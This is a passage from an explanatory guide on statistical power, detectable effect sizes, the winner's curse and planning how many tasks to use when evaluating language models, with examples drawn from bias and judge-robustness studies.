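All 52 biases passed the stricter test, but a third of the published 95% intervals include zero. The intervals come from a method for separate samples, which ignores the pairing. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions, with a published interval of 0.4 to 7.0 points. The p-value from the paired test implies a narrower interval of roughly 2.2 to 5.2 points.

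Many comparisons in *JudgeSense*, the study of how rewording affects judges, had less power. For each combination of judge and task, Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated the smallest detectable loss of agreement due to rewording:

| Task | Items | Average loss of agreement | Combinations with an effect too small to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | 250 | 18.1 points | 0 of 19 |
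| Factual accuracy | 250 | 5.7 | 10 of 24 |
| Preference between answers | 130 | 4.5 | 13 of 20 |
| Relevance of passages | 250 | 3.4 | 13 of 24 |

In the last column, an estimate is below its own smallest detectable effect when it is less than 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is the same as having a p-value above 0.005. Such an estimate can still be significant at the 5% level. Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from an observed result because it gives no information beyond the p-value.

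A better comparison uses an effect size chosen for its practical importance. Bellibatlu and colleagues considered a loss of less than 2 points unimportant. Claude Haiku's result for factual accuracy had a 95% interval of 2.0 to 7.2 points. That implies a smallest detectable effect of about 3.7 points, so even 250 items were too few to reliably detect a loss of 2 or 3 points in this case. They therefore based their main conclusions on averages across judges.

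### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

In the invented study, the smallest significant result is six gains and no losses, a difference of 30 points. If the true effect is 15 points, every significant result in the right direction is at least double the true effect. The average difference across all significant results would be about 34 points.

The same thing happens in any study with low power. A small true effect passes the significance threshold only when chance makes it look much larger. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and the exaggeration depends on the power:

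| Power | Average exaggeration of significant results |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 30% | 1.8 |
| 13% | 2.9 |
| 6% | 9.7 |

The figure for 13% power comes from *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020). The figure for 6% power comes from a 2014 simulation by Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, which *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes. In that simulation, 24% of the significant results also had the wrong sign.

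An exaggerated first result can also make the next study too small. Suppose an evaluator finds a 30-point rise and plans a follow-up with enough power to detect a rise of that size, which takes 38 separate tasks per setup. If the true rise is 15 points, the follow-up has only a 29% chance of detecting it, and missing it would look like evidence against a real effect.

Large studies can also overestimate effects if they test many of them against a strict threshold, because the estimates that pass are more likely to be too large than too small. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because their corrections hide borderline effects, but hiding those effects doesn't make the remaining estimates too small.

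Picking the best of several results also inflates the score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that this raised the top model's score by more than 1 point on seven of 14 benchmarks. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent the inflation, because it comes from sampling noise. An evaluator who tries ten system prompts and keeps the best one should therefore measure that prompt's rate again on new tasks.

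### Planning the number of tasks

An evaluator can plan a study in five steps:

1. State the claim. It should name the property, the two setups, the kinds of task it covers and the one comparison that matters most.
2. Choose the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
3. Run a pilot to estimate the share of tasks that change, the variation between repeated answers and the detector's errors.
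4. Calculate the number of tasks, then adjust it for related tasks, multiple tests and detector errors.
5. If the number exceeds the budget, narrow the claim before collecting the main data.

The second step requires judgment. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the researchers wanted to detect a 25% drop in a model's ability to persuade people, though they admit to having "no scientific justification for this number". They used a pilot to convert the drop into standard deviations, and simulations showed that they needed 500 people in each of four groups. Stating the target drop in advance is still useful because readers can then see which effects the study was too small to find.

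The pilot should not be used to estimate the difference itself, because an estimate from a small pilot can be far off. Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026), in *Memory Canonicalization*, tested whether rewriting stored notes about users makes different models interpret them more alike. With 172 notes, agreement about facts rose by 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the smallest effect the study could detect was about 0.033. They estimate that detecting an effect of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many notes. The data are also compatible with no effect, in which case no number of notes would be enough.

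The other pilot estimates are uncertain too. Finding 5 changed tasks out of 20 is compatible with a true share of 11% to 47%. A 15-point difference requires a share of at least 15%, so the number of tasks needed could be anywhere from 50 to 162. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding a margin to the number of tasks calculated from a pilot. Planning for a share of 35% instead of 25%, for example, would raise that number from 85 to 120.

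When no formula fits the design, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The evaluator generates artificial results with an assumed effect, runs the planned test on them and repeats this thousands of times. The power is the share of these runs that give a significant result in the right direction. The evaluator should try several plausible assumptions, since the true values are unknown.

If the budget covers only 60 tasks and a quarter of them change, the smallest detectable difference is about 18 points. The evaluator can accept that limit, restrict the claim to one category, or report a single rate with its interval. Claiming instead that the setups are equivalent would not save money, because showing that they differ by less than 10 points takes about 215 tasks if a quarter change and the true difference is zero.

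The evaluator also has to decide in advance when to stop collecting data. Vadnere and Lonarkar checked their averages at five points during collection, and the trend that looked strongest early was not significant at the end. Anyone who tests after every batch and stops at the first significant result will get false alarms far more than 5% of the time.

Planned interim tests avoid this problem. Arcuschin and colleagues started with about 200 pairs and doubled the sample at each stage. To count as significant with a quarter of the data, a result had to be twice as many standard errors from zero as at the end. They also dropped comparisons that had less than a 1% chance of becoming significant. Together, these rules saved about a third of the cost. Kotawala also considers a test that stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results, but on MMLU-Pro it needed about 2.15 times as many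 questions as a single test.

### What 20 tasks can still do

Twenty tasks can be enough to detect a very large effect. If a prompt adds caveats and never removes any, the exact McNemar test has 80% power to detect a difference of about 37 percentage points. A prompt that raised the caveat rate from 25% to 75% would almost certainly produce a significant result.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student essays written with AI help, had about 20 essays per gender in each condition, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Essays written with a deliberately biased model differed between genders by 1.5 standard deviations, which was clear evidence of an effect. With a neutral model, the difference was 0.2 and not significant, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate bias.

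A small set can also show that a behavior is possible: one confirmed case proves that a model can reveal a password, whatever the rate. With only 20 answers, an evaluator can read them all and find ambiguous tasks and detector errors before running a larger study.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A set this small is enough early on because changes to the agent often have large effects, but more mature agents may need larger sets. Miller's advice to use at least 1,000 questions is for detecting smaller differences, of about 3 points. When tasks are chosen because an agent failed them once, however, some of the later improvement will be due to chance. If an unchanged agent would pass half of them on a second attempt, its score would rise by 50 points. The evaluator should therefore rerun the old version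 alongside the new one.

The strongest argument for small task sets is that experts can design each task carefully. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. It also recommends including cases where the tested behavior should not occur. Twenty careful tasks give a wide interval around the right rate. A thousand generated tasks with unclear criteria may narrow the interval, but the rate they measure may be meaningless.

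Experts can also choose tasks that matter in themselves, and then collecting more answers per task can replace adding new tasks. Suppose a hospital's doctors write 20 requests that cover its most important uses, and the variance within a task is 1/6 under each of two setups, as in Miller's example. Six answers to each request under each setup, 240 in total, would give 80% power to detect a 15-point difference on those requests.
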